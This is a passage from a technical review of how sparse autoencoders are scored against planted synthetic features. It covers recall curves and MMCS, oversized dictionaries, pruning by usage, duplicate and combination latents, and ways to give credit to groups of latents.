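JumpReLU learns a separate firing cut-off for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together. With uneven frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not reveal that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others. The paper states the 0.8 threshold only for BatchTopK's count of 3 and gives no threshold for the percentages. Even 3 matches are too many to be due to chance, because random directions in 100 dimensions almost never reach a cosine of 0.8.

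Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on every vector makes it harder for training to find other ways of reconstructing the data. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

#### Results by frequency

Recall over the whole planted set doesn't show which features the SAEs found. When the features had uneven frequencies, all four designs recovered almost only the most common ones. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common.

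This pattern matters because the experiment spread feature frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a small number of features produce most of the activity. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If an SAE found exactly the most common features, weighting each planted feature by how often it is active would therefore raise a recall of 8% to about 55%, and a recall of 43% to nearly 99%.

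Both versions are legitimate. Unweighted recall suits someone who wants a complete list of features, including rare ones that might matter for safety. Weighted recall is closer to what training optimizes, since missing a feature that is active three times in a million vectors barely affects reconstruction. Reporting recall separately for several frequency bands gives readers both kinds of information.

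Differences in frequency cannot explain the failures on the other dataset, where every feature was equally common. Three designs did even worse there than with uneven frequencies, plausibly because no features were especially common, so none were easy to learn first.

#### How far the result extends

Real features are correlated, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding correlations would only make recovery harder. They also trained the four designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's more structured benchmark, where they reported MMCS instead of the share of features recovered. TopK again did best, with an MMCS of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for JumpReLU and 0.49 for BatchTopK, although all three explained between 88.9% and 89.7% of the variance.

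The advantage of TopK may not carry over to language models. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with random frozen parts scored about as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on planted data is an artefact of the simple setup. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Their main argument is that these tests cannot show whether an SAE has found real features, and if so, the tests cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

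The dictionaries in this experiment were not oversized, so the results do not show whether extra latents would have helped. A wider dictionary might have found more of the rare features, but the extra latents could also have lowered precision.

### The whole curve instead of one cut-off

Computing recall at every threshold takes no extra training and almost no extra computation, because the best cosine for each planted feature is already in the table. The resulting curve starts at 1 and falls as the threshold rises. In the running example, recall stays at 1.00 up to a threshold of 0.8 and then drops to 0.67.

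The area under this curve is the MMCS, provided no best cosine is negative:

MMCS = ∫₀¹ recall(t) dt

A planted feature with a best cosine of 0.8 counts as found at every threshold from 0 to 0.8, so it contributes 0.8 to the area before averaging. For the running example, the area is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.93, which is the MMCS calculated earlier. Likewise, the area under the precision curve equals the reverse average, 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.86.

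A single average and a single threshold each discard something the curve keeps. Consider two dictionaries with an MMCS of 0.65:

- Dictionary A has an exact latent for half of the planted features, and its best cosine for each of the others is 0.3.
- Dictionary B has a best cosine of 0.65 for every planted feature.

A recovers half of the features at a threshold of either 0.8 or 0.6, while B recovers none at 0.8 and all of them at 0.6. Which dictionary looks better therefore depends on the threshold, and MMCS does not distinguish them. The BatchTopK result of 0.49 on the structured benchmark is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that about 40% of the features have an exact latent and the rest have only chance matches, or that nearly every feature has a mediocre match.

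The curve also shows how much the exact threshold matters. Where it is flat, few features have a best cosine in that range, so moving the threshold there changes the count little. In Schnass's failed runs, the recovered directions were very close to their planted partners and the missing ones had best cosines of at most 0.77, so any threshold between 0.8 and about 0.99 gives nearly the same count. Paulo and Belrose found a gap between two groups of cosines, which would appear as a similar flatter stretch and is therefore a sensible place for a cut-off.

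Where the curve is steep, a small improvement in many latents can look like the discovery of many new features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the share of latents that met the 0.7 threshold rose from 2.2% to 28.9% with ten times as much training data. The extra data may have produced new matches, or it may have moved near-matches from just below the threshold to just above it. Plotting a curve for each amount of data would distinguish the two.

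Noise also makes the curve steep at the strict end. If the part of a learned direction perpendicular to the planted feature is 15% as long as the part along it, the direction's cosine with the feature is 0.989. A threshold of 0.98 accepts this latent but 0.99 rejects it, even though it is clearly close enough to the feature for most purposes.

A curve for the whole planted set can hide differences between common and rare features, so it is best to draw one for each frequency band. Without planted features, the relationship between frequency and matching can be hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M from different random starts. The latents that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all the other SAEs, while the rarest tended to have none. But many latents without counterparts fired more often than the average latent shared by all nine.

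## What an oversized dictionary contains after training

Training can get stuck when a dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are planted features. In Schnass's failed runs, a learned entry settled midway between two planted directions. A spare latent could in principle learn a missing direction. Several groups have tested whether larger dictionaries recover more features, and their experiments also show what happens to the leftover latents.

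### Recovery improves, then gets worse

In *Empirical Study of the Benefits of Overparameterization in Learning Latent Variable Models*, Buhai, Halpern and colleagues (2019) gave early evidence that extra latents help a model recover true features. Most of their tests used a model in which hidden binary causes switch on observed binary variables. They planted eight main causes and trained models with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 latents, each size 500 times from random starting points. On all seven datasets, models with extra latents recovered more causes than models with exactly eight. On a dataset of small images, recovery peaked at 32 latents, and adding more did little harm.

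Sulam and colleagues then studied dictionary learning itself. As a formula, their distance between the planted and learned directions is:

D = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ min(‖gᵢ − uⱼ‖², ‖gᵢ + uⱼ‖²)

For unit vectors, the distance D gives the same information as MMCS with absolute cosines, because D = 2(1 − MMCS). The running example has an MMCS of 0.93 and a distance of 0.13.

The main experiment had 70 planted directions in 50 dimensions and only 300 training vectors, each combining three directions, so each direction appeared in about 13 training vectors on average. As the dictionary grew beyond 70 entries, its distance to the planted set and its reconstruction error on new data both fell, then rose again once the dictionary became too large for the training set. The largest dictionary had 500 entries, enough to store each of the 300 training vectors as its own entry. Larger training sets reduced this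 overfitting. Extra entries also helped with two other learning methods, though less.

Chance matches alone would lower D by about 0.16 between 70 and 500 entries. Sulam and colleagues also cut the large dictionaries back to 70 entries without using the planted set, which controls for this. The reduced dictionaries still recovered the planted directions considerably better than dictionaries trained with 70 entries from the start.

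More random starting directions make it likelier that one begins near each planted direction, but this seems to explain only part of the better recovery. Buhai and colleagues tracked which latent matched which planted cause and found that the pairs kept changing until late in training. Sulam and colleagues took the entries that survived their cut, reset them to their original starting directions and retrained them without the others. Recovery got worse, so the discarded entries had contributed something during training, though it is not yet known what.

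### Good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery

Sulam and colleagues also tried to explain the improvement with a theorem that ties D to reconstruction error. Let Rₛ be half the average squared error when each vector is rebuilt from its best s latents, and let k be the number of active features. The version that their proof supports is:

(2/k) Rₖ ≤ D ≤ (4/k) R₁ − (2/k)(k − 1)ζ

The correction ζ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the directions overlap more. Their main text puts a factor of 4/k in front of it, but the proof in the appendix has 2/k. They then replace R₁ with its value on the training data plus an allowance for overfitting, which grows with more latents and shrinks with more training vectors. A larger dictionary lowers the training value but raises the allowance, the same trade-off as in the experiment.

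The lower bound holds, so a dictionary that reconstructs badly with k latents cannot be close to the planted one. The upper bound fails in general. Suppose every vector has two active planted features, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1, and the dictionary consists of every sum and difference of two planted directions, scaled to unit length. A single latent then reconstructs any vector exactly, so R₁ is 0 and the theorem implies that D is 0 too. But if the planted directions are at right angles, no latent has a cosine above 0.71 with any of them, and D is 0.59. The proof wrongly assumes that the choice of latent is independent of the coefficients, which in fact determine which latent fits best.

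For 70 planted features, this dictionary would need 4,830 latents, far more than the 500 in the experiment. The counterexample therefore doesn't contradict the measured improvement, but the theorem can't explain that improvement.

On noiseless data, a dictionary whose latents combine planted directions can at best match the planted dictionary, which already reconstructs everything. Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hiding Data Helps* that such a dictionary can have a lower expected error than the planted one when the data is noisy, however strong the signal and however much data there is. If each latent combines two planted directions, k latents can replace 2k, and training can use the spare capacity to fit the noise. The resulting dictionary stays a fixed distance from the planted directions despite its lower error.

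When the coefficients are bounded, the dictionary in their proof has on the order of N²d elements, or about 245,000 for 70 features in 50 dimensions, ignoring constant factors. Moderate oversizing looks much safer. When Sulam and colleagues added noise to their own data, the advantage of larger dictionaries shrank smoothly.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a remedy called masking. For each vector, the algorithm chooses latents and coefficients using only some of the coordinates, then measures the error on the others. Noise in one coordinate carries no information about noise in another, so fitting the noise does not reduce the measured error. Masking recovered the planted directions better than ordinary training in all their experiments, and the gap widened as the dictionary became more oversized.

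### The sparsity setting has to change with the size

The early evidence on SAEs comes from Conjecture's 2022 experiments. The team planted twice as many features as dimensions and varied the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty λ. Dictionaries one to eight times the size of the planted set recovered it almost completely, and MMCS declined only slowly for larger dictionaries.

Larger dictionaries needed larger penalties. The team suggested that this may explain the slow decline, since a penalty that suits a small dictionary is too weak for a large one. At the planted size, penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3 all worked.

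Later work confirms that the wrong sparsity alone can ruin recovery. *Sparse but Wrong* describes a toy model with 50 correlated features, 11 of them active on average, and an SAE with 50 latents. The SAE learned the features exactly when its average number of active latents was also 11, and mixed them together when the number was too low or too high. Song and colleagues also found that recovery peaked when k matched the number of active features, using TopK SAEs on 40 features with eight active. Setting k too low hurt recovery more than setting it too high. Widening the dictionary without adjusting the sparsity setting therefore tests two changes at once.

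The penalty also affects how many duplicates remain, but it does not remove them directly. The penalty is 4λ whether one latent fires at 4 or two identical latents fire at 2 each. Under TopK, firing both would use two of the k places, so training favors firing only one at a time. Both copies can still remain if they fire at different times, like u3 and u4 in the running example.

Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, measured redundancy on simulated gene-expression data with known variables. In TopK SAEs, the number of latents per variable grew roughly exponentially with dictionary size, regardless of k. In SAEs with a penalty, the growth depended strongly on the penalty, and the best of these SAEs had one to five latents per variable.

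### Close matches and clear misses

Sulam and colleagues examined the surplus entries by training a dictionary of 100 entries on 500 vectors built from the same 70 directions. They plotted each entry's similarity to its closest planted direction against the share of training vectors that used the entry. The entries fell into two separate groups. One group lay very close to planted directions, and the other was far from all of them. Entries in the first group were used by a much larger share of the vectors.

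Usage, unlike similarity, can be computed without knowing the planted set. Sulam and colleagues use it to shrink the dictionary after training, keeping the N entries with the highest usage and discarding the rest. Most of the entries they kept would also have been chosen by a comparison with the planted directions. The others were mistakes, which is why the shrunken dictionary scored somewhat worse than the full one.

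Buhai and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern, but in their models the surplus latents were either almost unused or near-duplicates of latents that matched a planted cause. They therefore first discarded latents with very low usage, then kept only the most used latent from each cluster of duplicates.

#### What the guarantee covers

Sulam and colleagues support their rule with a second theorem. Suppose every planted direction has at least one learned entry within a squared distance of ε, and call every entry farther than that from all planted directions a leftover. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between two planted directions, and ν the largest between a planted direction and a leftover. If the number of active features satisfies

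k ≤ (1 − ε/2 + √ε + μ) / (μ + √ε + ν)

then the entry with the largest absolute dot product with the data vector is never a leftover. If usage counts only this top entry for each vector, every leftover has a usage of zero.

The condition is easiest to meet when the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. With μ and ν both at 0.1, it allows five active features if the matches are exact, but only three if the matches have a cosine of 0.99 (ε = 0.02).

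The theorem's condition is far stricter in the experiment. Among 70 random directions in 50 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is typically about 0.48. If the leftover entries also behaved like random directions, the right-hand side would be about 1.6 even with exact matches, so the theorem would cover only vectors with one active feature. The experiment's vectors had three, and its usage counts included all the entries used for a vector, not only the top one. The rule worked well anyway, but this is an empirical result, and the theorem gives little help in predicting where else the rule will work.

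#### When usage misleads

The theorem shows only that the top entry will be a good one. The N most used entries can still miss some of the N planted features if there are duplicates among them. In the running example, u1, u2, u3 and u4 each fire on 10% of the data, so a rule that keeps three latents has to break a four-way tie. If it keeps both copies of q, it loses either u1 or u2. If q were active 30% of the time, its two copies would fire on 15% each, and the rule would always keep both. Merging duplicates first, as Buhai and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

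Pruning by usage can remove good latents for rare features, because a perfect latent fires only as often as its feature occurs. Merging cannot fix this. Sulam and colleagues gave all 70 features the same frequency, about 4%, so low usage was a good sign of a bad entry. In the uneven data of Korznikov and colleagues, the rarest features were active on about three vectors in a million. A leftover latent that fired on one vector in 10,000 would rank above a perfect latent for such a feature, because it would fire about 30 times as often. Buhai and colleagues' cut-off for causes would have removed anything with an estimated frequency below 2%. On planted data, an experimenter can check for this loss by computing recall in each frequency band before and after pruning.

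The rule also requires N, which nobody knows for a real network. Sulam and colleagues noticed that the least-used entry was used much less once the dictionary exceeded 70 entries, and they suggest using this drop to estimate N. Dead latents gave a similar signal in Conjecture's toy data. Unless the penalty was too high, they almost never appeared until the dictionary was larger than the planted set.

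Neither signal is likely to carry over to more realistic data. On the SynthSAEBench data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found dead latents even in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had only a quarter as many latents as there were planted features. These latents fired occasionally, but rarely enough to count as dead. When some features occur much less often than others, the least used latent may also correspond to a rare feature.

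### Agreement with the truth and agreement between runs

Surplus latents also make a dictionary harder to reproduce. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents for 80 planted features. These SAEs had an MCC of 0.95 with the planted set but only 0.77 between runs, even though all features were equally common and the SAEs had the correct sparsity, with eight active.

Song and colleagues call the cause selection ambiguity, meaning that when a feature has several good matches, the Hungarian algorithm can pick different ones in different runs. They measure the overlap between the 80 latents in one run that match the planted set and the 80 in the same run that best match another run. This overlap rose during training but never became complete. The baseline is 50%, the average overlap between two random halves of a 160-latent dictionary.

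However, choosing between equally good copies doesn't lower the MCC by itself. If both runs had two perfect latents for every feature, the algorithm could pair them in many ways, and the MCC between runs would be 1.0 each time. The MCC falls when the runs have different numbers of copies of each feature. Suppose one run has three latents for p and one for q, and another has one for p and three for q, with p and q at right angles. Each run has an MCC of 1.0 with the planted set. Between runs, two of the four pairs match perfectly and the other two score 0, so the MCC is 0.50.

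The two scores also cover different latents. The MCC with the planted set averages over only the best 80, while the MCC between runs averages over all 160. In each run, the best 80 match the truth at about 0.95, so if their errors are unrelated, they should agree between runs at about 0.90. The other 80 would then have to average about 0.64 to bring the total to 0.77. Some of them could be good duplicates and others no better than chance.

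The opposite case is a dictionary that is much too small. With 80 latents for 800 planted features, both scores were lower:

| Latents | Planted features | MCC with the planted set | Chance level | MCC between runs | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The chance levels are for random directions in 20 dimensions, the number that Song and colleagues list for their runs with 800 features. This assumes that the oversized runs also used 20 dimensions. One-to-one matching would make the chance levels slightly lower. After correction for chance, a score of 0.75 becomes only about 0.2, compared with almost 0.9 for the oversized dictionary.

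Low agreement between runs therefore can't tell an observer whether a dictionary is too large or too small.

### Whether real dictionaries are ever oversized

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the oversized case unrealistic because, in their view, an SAE for a language model always has fewer latents than the model has features. They therefore recommend 4,096 latents for their 16,384 planted features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* follows this recommendation and assumes that such an SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most common features.

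Two observations support this view. The first is that very wide dictionaries for language models still seem to miss features. The best-known example is Claude 3 Sonnet, whose largest dictionary also had about 22 million latents that were not live. A dictionary can therefore have unused latents while there are still features left to learn, and missing features do not prove that it is too small, since training may have failed to find them.

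*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has too few latents for a set of correlated features, it reduces its error by mixing part of an unrepresented feature into a latent for another. In a toy model, an SAE with one latent was trained on two orthogonal features. The second feature was active 20% of the time that the first was, and never without it. The latent's cosine similarity with the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity with the first. When the SAE had two latents and the features were correlated but the second could also be active without the first, the SAE learned both correctly.

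To test whether SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B were too small, researchers added 64 latents to them and continued training. If the old latents had been carrying parts of missing features, the new latents should take over those parts, moving the old decoder directions along the new ones. The researchers measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. This excess movement fell steeply as width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. The result is good evidence that narrow SAEs are too small, but weaker evidence for the widest ones, because new latents that split or duplicate existing features might also shift the old ones.

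Song and colleagues agree that dictionaries are too small overall but argue that parts of them can still be oversized. Feature frequencies in language are very uneven, and a dictionary that devotes most of its latents to common features may have more than it needs for them. They define a local redundancy factor for a group of planted features:

R = (latents allocated to the group) / (features in the group)

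A group with R above 1 is locally oversized, even if the whole dictionary has far fewer latents than features.

One experiment on how latents are allocated used 800 features in ten groups of 80, with some groups much more common than others. Each data vector combined eight features from a single group, and the SAE had 80 latents. The number of latents per group rose roughly as the group's probability to the power 1.4. Common groups therefore received more than their proportional share, and their features were better recovered.

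That result supports uneven allocation, but the experiment could not have produced an R above 1. The whole dictionary had 80 latents, and each group had 80 features. The count also came from one-to-one matching, which never assigns a group more latents than it has features. For the mildest imbalance in the experiment, the fitted power law gives the most common group about 36 latents for its 80 features, an R of 0.45.

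Song and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, closer to the situation they have in mind, with 50,000 groups of eight features and dictionaries of up to 10,000 latents. If the same power law held there, the most common group would receive roughly 75 of 1,000 latents, about nine for each of its features. However, they measured agreement between runs rather than this allocation. Agreement was higher for more frequently active latents, especially in the larger dictionaries. They found the same trend in a TopK SAE on Pythia 160M, where matched latents had an average cosine of 0.51 in the rarest band and 0.96 in the most common one.

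This pattern fits local redundancy but doesn't establish it. Common features would agree well between runs whether each had exactly one good latent or several near-identical copies in both runs. Song and colleagues themselves say that surplus latents should make agreement worse. Assigning each latent to its closest planted feature, with a minimum similarity, would distinguish these cases on their simulated data, because the number of latents assigned to a group of features can exceed the number of features in the group.

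Local redundancy is still plausible. If it occurs, tests with an oversized dictionary are informative about the common features of a real model, but much less so about the rare ones. A real dictionary probably has too few latents for the rare features, so missing features and mixtures are the more likely faults there.

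## One planted feature spread over several latents

An oversized dictionary can contain several latents for one planted feature. These latents may be copies of each other, divide the feature into finer varieties, or mix it with other planted features. Counting the surplus latents does not distinguish these cases, and a score that works well for one case can be badly wrong for another.

### Copies, varieties and mixtures

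Duplicate latents share one direction and split the feature's occurrences between them, as u3 and u4 do in the running example. Schnass found that duplicates also arise in training, as did Buhai and colleagues.

Sub-feature latents each respond to one variety of a feature, and their directions differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) retells an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which one SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

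Combination latents fire when two or more planted features are active together, and they point along the sum of those features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, every data vector is the sum of one of three colours and one of three shapes, and all six directions are at right angles to each other. A dictionary with one latent per planted feature needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one per combination, needs only one. If both features have size 1, the sparsity penalty falls from 2λ for two separate latents to 1.41λ for one latent along their sum, which fires at 1.41. With three extra latents, training can therefore lower the loss by replacing all six single-feature latents with nine combination latents.

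#### Moving latents between real dictionaries

Leask and colleagues studied what extra latents add in a real model by inserting latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one, which they call SAE stitching. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They call a latent novel if inserting it improved reconstruction, because it carried information that the narrower SAE had missed. They call it a reconstruction latent if inserting it made reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE was representing the same information twice.

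Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues counted a latent as novel if its highest decoder cosine with any latent in the narrower SAE was below 0.7. By a measure of this kind, 657 of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE have a cosine of about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59, twice the rise in the larger one. So wider dictionaries use only part of their extra capacity for splitting. The estimated share depends on the cut-off, which Leask and colleagues lowered to 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

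Reconstruction latents had to replace their counterparts in groups, so Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose similarity was above the cut-off and swapped each connected group as a whole. On average, the swaps improved reconstruction and reduced the number of active latents. Some groups were ordinary splits, with one latent in the narrower SAE linked to two in the wider one. In others, one latent in the wider SAE was close to several in the narrower one, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square".

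To look for mixtures directly, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. When a language model was given descriptions of the entries that made up a latent, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

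This is good evidence that latents in wide dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that those components are the model's real features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and its entries can be mixtures too, because it is also trained to be sparse.

#### Combinations of planted features

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) planted two sets of two features, with each data vector containing one feature from each set. A small network compressed the vectors into two dimensions, storing the two features of each set in opposite directions. SAEs trained on the compressed vectors learned the four possible combinations instead of the four planted features, over a wide range of learning rates and penalties.

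A short calculation shows why. Suppose the two active features have sizes a and b, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Latents along the planted directions fire at a and b, so their activations add up to 1 on average. Latents along the four diagonals can also reconstruct every vector exactly. Two of them fire, and their activations add up to:

(a + b)/√2 + |a − b|/√2 = √2 × max(a, b)

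This averages 0.94, so the combinations have a slightly lower penalty. If the two sizes are always equal, the combinations' penalty falls to 0.71, compared with 1.

In a harder test of this explanation, Anders and colleagues made 75% of the vectors contain only one planted feature. The SAEs then found planted features more often, but still not reliably. The penalty cannot fully explain these failures. A single feature of size a incurs a penalty of a with its own latent but 1.41a with diagonal ones, so the planted dictionary has the lower average penalty, 0.63 against 0.77. The remaining failures must come from training that settles on a worse solution, or from SAEs that give up some reconstruction accuracy.

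Anders and colleagues expect the problem to lessen in larger settings. Two sets of n features form n² pairs with one feature from each set, so each pair becomes rare as n grows. Conjecture recovered much larger planted sets almost completely, which fits this expectation. The problem could persist for two features that almost always occur together.

### What splitting does to each score

Suppose several duplicate latents divide up a planted feature and never fire together. A latent that carries a share s of the feature's energy has a co-activation of √s with it, because E[aᵢzⱼ] and E[zⱼ²] both equal s × E[aᵢ²]. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for any number of latents. The shares add up to 1, so the squared co-activations do too. With a threshold of 0.71 or higher, at most one latent can therefore pass, and none passes if the split is even. At a threshold of 0.9, a latent has to carry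 at least 81% of the energy to pass.

The common threshold of 0.7 lies just below this boundary, so results near the boundary are erratic. Both halves of an even split score 0.707 and pass, but only the larger part of a 52–48 split does.

Firing F1 depends on when a latent fires, not on its energy. A duplicate that fires only when the feature is active, and on a fraction r of those occasions, has a precision of 1 and a recall of r, so its F1 is 2r/(1 + r). If n latents split the occasions equally, each has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two latents and 0.18 for ten.

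The two activity measures, co-activation and F1, can also rank the latents differently. Suppose a feature has size 1 in 90% of the cases where it is active and size 5 in the other 10%, and each size has its own latent. The latent for size 5 carries 74% of the energy, so its co-activation is 0.86, but its F1 is only 0.18. The latent for size 1 has a co-activation of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.95.

Every duplicate has a decoder cosine of 1, even when the duplicates divide the feature unevenly. The cosine is lower for sub-features and combinations. The table compares the best single latent in each case, assuming constant sizes. The two sub-feature latents each have a shared part and a separate part of equal length. The combination latents are blue circle, blue square and blue triangle, scored against the planted feature "blue", with all shapes equally common.

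| Latents | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | F1 of one latent | F1 of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two duplicates | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Two sub-features | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Three combinations | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each colour-shape latent points midway between its colour feature and its shape feature, so it has a cosine of 0.71 with both and can count as a match for both. At a threshold of 0.7, all six planted features and all nine latents have a match, but at 0.72 none do.

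The last column scores each group as a single detector, and the score is perfect in all three cases. Crediting groups therefore avoids the low scores of individual parts, but it doesn't show what kind of splitting took place. An experimenter who credits groups should also report the cosines between the latents and the planted feature, and check whether the rest of each latent's direction matches another planted feature.

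### Giving credit to a group

A group score needs a rule for deciding which latents belong together. If the experimenter can choose the group freely after seeing the results, almost any feature can appear to have a match.

#### Firing of the union

The simplest group detector fires whenever any of its latents does. The union of u3 and u4 fires exactly when q is active, so its F1 for q is 1.0.

A large dictionary contains so many latents that some group of them can produce the same score by chance. Suppose a feature is active on 20 of 1,000 test vectors, and the dictionary has 10,000 unrelated latents that each fire on one random vector. About ten latents fire on any given vector, so there are almost certainly 20 latents that together fire on exactly the vectors where the feature is active. Their union has an F1 of 1.0. On new data, the same 20 latents together fire on a random 2% of vectors,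 and the F1 falls to about 0.02.

Choosing the group on one part of the data and scoring it on another removes matches of this kind, but not groups that fit for a real, uninteresting reason. A dictionary with no latent for "animal" could still have one for every species, and their union would detect animals perfectly on any data. Reporting the best F1 for each group size shows whether the match needed two latents or fifty. Subtracting a penalty for each extra latent accounts for group size in a single score, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary.

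Shuffling the planted feature's record gives a chance level here too, if the experimenter repeats the whole search for a group after each shuffle.

Restricting the search also helps. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, consider the reverse case, where one latent may respond to several known features. They describe some latents as responding to any of up to ten names, out of 216. They add names in order of individual F1, so they consider only ten unions per latent, although there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten names.

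#### Regression on several latents

Regression uses the sizes of the activations as well as their timing. The experimenter fits a weighted sum of the group's activations to the planted coefficient and reports R², the share of the coefficient's variance that the sum explains. In the running example, q's coefficient is always z₃ + z₄, so a group of those two latents gives an R² of 1.0.

If the group can include every latent, however, regression tests only reconstruction. Suppose the planted directions are at right angles and the dictionary reconstructs each vector exactly, with no offset. The coefficient of feature i is then:

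aᵢ = gᵢ · x = Σⱼ zⱼ(gᵢ · uⱼ)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of activations, whatever the latents represent. For example, a dictionary with two latents for each coordinate of the space, one for positive values and one for negative values, would get a perfect R² for every planted feature without having learned any of them.

Limiting the number of latents exposes this dictionary, because a typical planted direction has some component along nearly every coordinate. Held-out data does not expose it, because the formula also holds for new vectors, but held-out data is still necessary to catch overfitting. On the vectors used for fitting, m unrelated latents explain about m/(n − 1) of the variance in n vectors. With 200 vectors, 160 unrelated latents give an R² of about 0.80. If the experimenter picks the best m latents from a larger dictionary, the random baseline must include the same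 selection.

#### How many latents a sparse probe needs

Chanin and colleagues count splits in Gemma Scope SAEs with sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to k latents. They train a classifier on all latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keep the k latents with the largest weights. They then train a new classifier on those k latents and measure its F1. If going from k to k + 1 raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the additional latent as part of a split.

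One SAE had two latents for tokens that begin with L, one for lowercase and one for capitals. The probe's F1 rose sharply when it could use both. For the letter N, a second latent made little difference. Across the collection of SAEs, such splits were more common in the sparser ones.

This method reports the size of the group, and its threshold penalizes larger groups. Chanin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.03 after looking at cases in which splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.10. In an ideal split, if the last latent covers a fraction x of the feature's occurrences, adding it raises F1 from 2(1 − x)/(2 − x) to 1, a gain of x/(2 − x). This gain exceeds 0.03 only if x is above about 6%. A feature can therefore look unsplit when one latent covers most of its occurrences and many others each cover a few.

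A jump in the probe's score can occur without a split. A linear classifier can give a latent a negative weight, so a second latent may help by marking where the first one fires wrongly. Requiring positive weights, or checking that each latent has high precision by itself, rules this out. Chanin and colleagues guard against overfitting by training their probes on 80% of the tokens and testing on the rest. Training a probe on shuffled labels would show how large a jump the search for latents can produce by chance.

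#### Comparing subspaces

Another way to match a group of latents to a planted feature is to measure the share of the planted direction's squared length that lies within the group's span, the set of all weighted sums of its decoder directions. One colour-shape latent that contains blue captures 50% of "blue", the three that contain blue together capture 75%, and all nine colour-shape latents capture 83%.

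Large groups of latents capture much of a feature by chance. On average, m random directions in d dimensions capture m/d of any fixed direction, so ten random latents capture 1.3% in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small but 31% in 32 dimensions. Any d linearly independent latents capture everything, so an overcomplete dictionary can always get a perfect score if group size is unlimited. The right baseline is again the same kind of search, run on random directions. Held-out data doesn't help because the measure uses only the decoder weights.

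Gerasimov and colleagues used subspaces to study latents that rarely reappear in other training runs. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each data vector was the sum of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in other runs only about 25% of the time and matched the planted directions poorly. But the subspaces those latents spanned were more similar across runs than a random baseline.

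Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as recovery of the subspace without recovery of the individual features. The claim that the subspace was recovered seems too strong. Their usual criterion for reappearance is a cosine of at least 0.7, an angle of about 45° or less. If each run had 20 latents scattered at random within the plane, at least one would lie within 45° of a given direction in the plane 99.7% of the time. If the toy experiment used that criterion, a reappearance rate of 25% means that most of the latents pointed well outside the plane. The runs shared some structure, but their latents were not just different directions within the correct subspace.

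A further test suggests that the missing directions were still present in what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Gerasimov and colleagues took vectors on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the contributions of the other latents, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the planted directions much better than the original latents did. However, the method depends on knowing how many features to look for. Retraining the encoder with the new directions also did not improve reconstruction.

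A similar pattern appeared in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. The leading directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as the other run's own leading directions did. However, the unstable latents effectively spanned about 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace that large would capture about 60% of any direction, so the agreement is informative mainly when the comparison uses far fewer dimensions.

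#### Optimal transport

The transport plan of Suvorikova and colleagues divides each feature's energy among latents, so it credits groups of latents without a separate search. For q and its two duplicates alone, the plan assigns half of q's weight to each duplicate, so together they get all of it.

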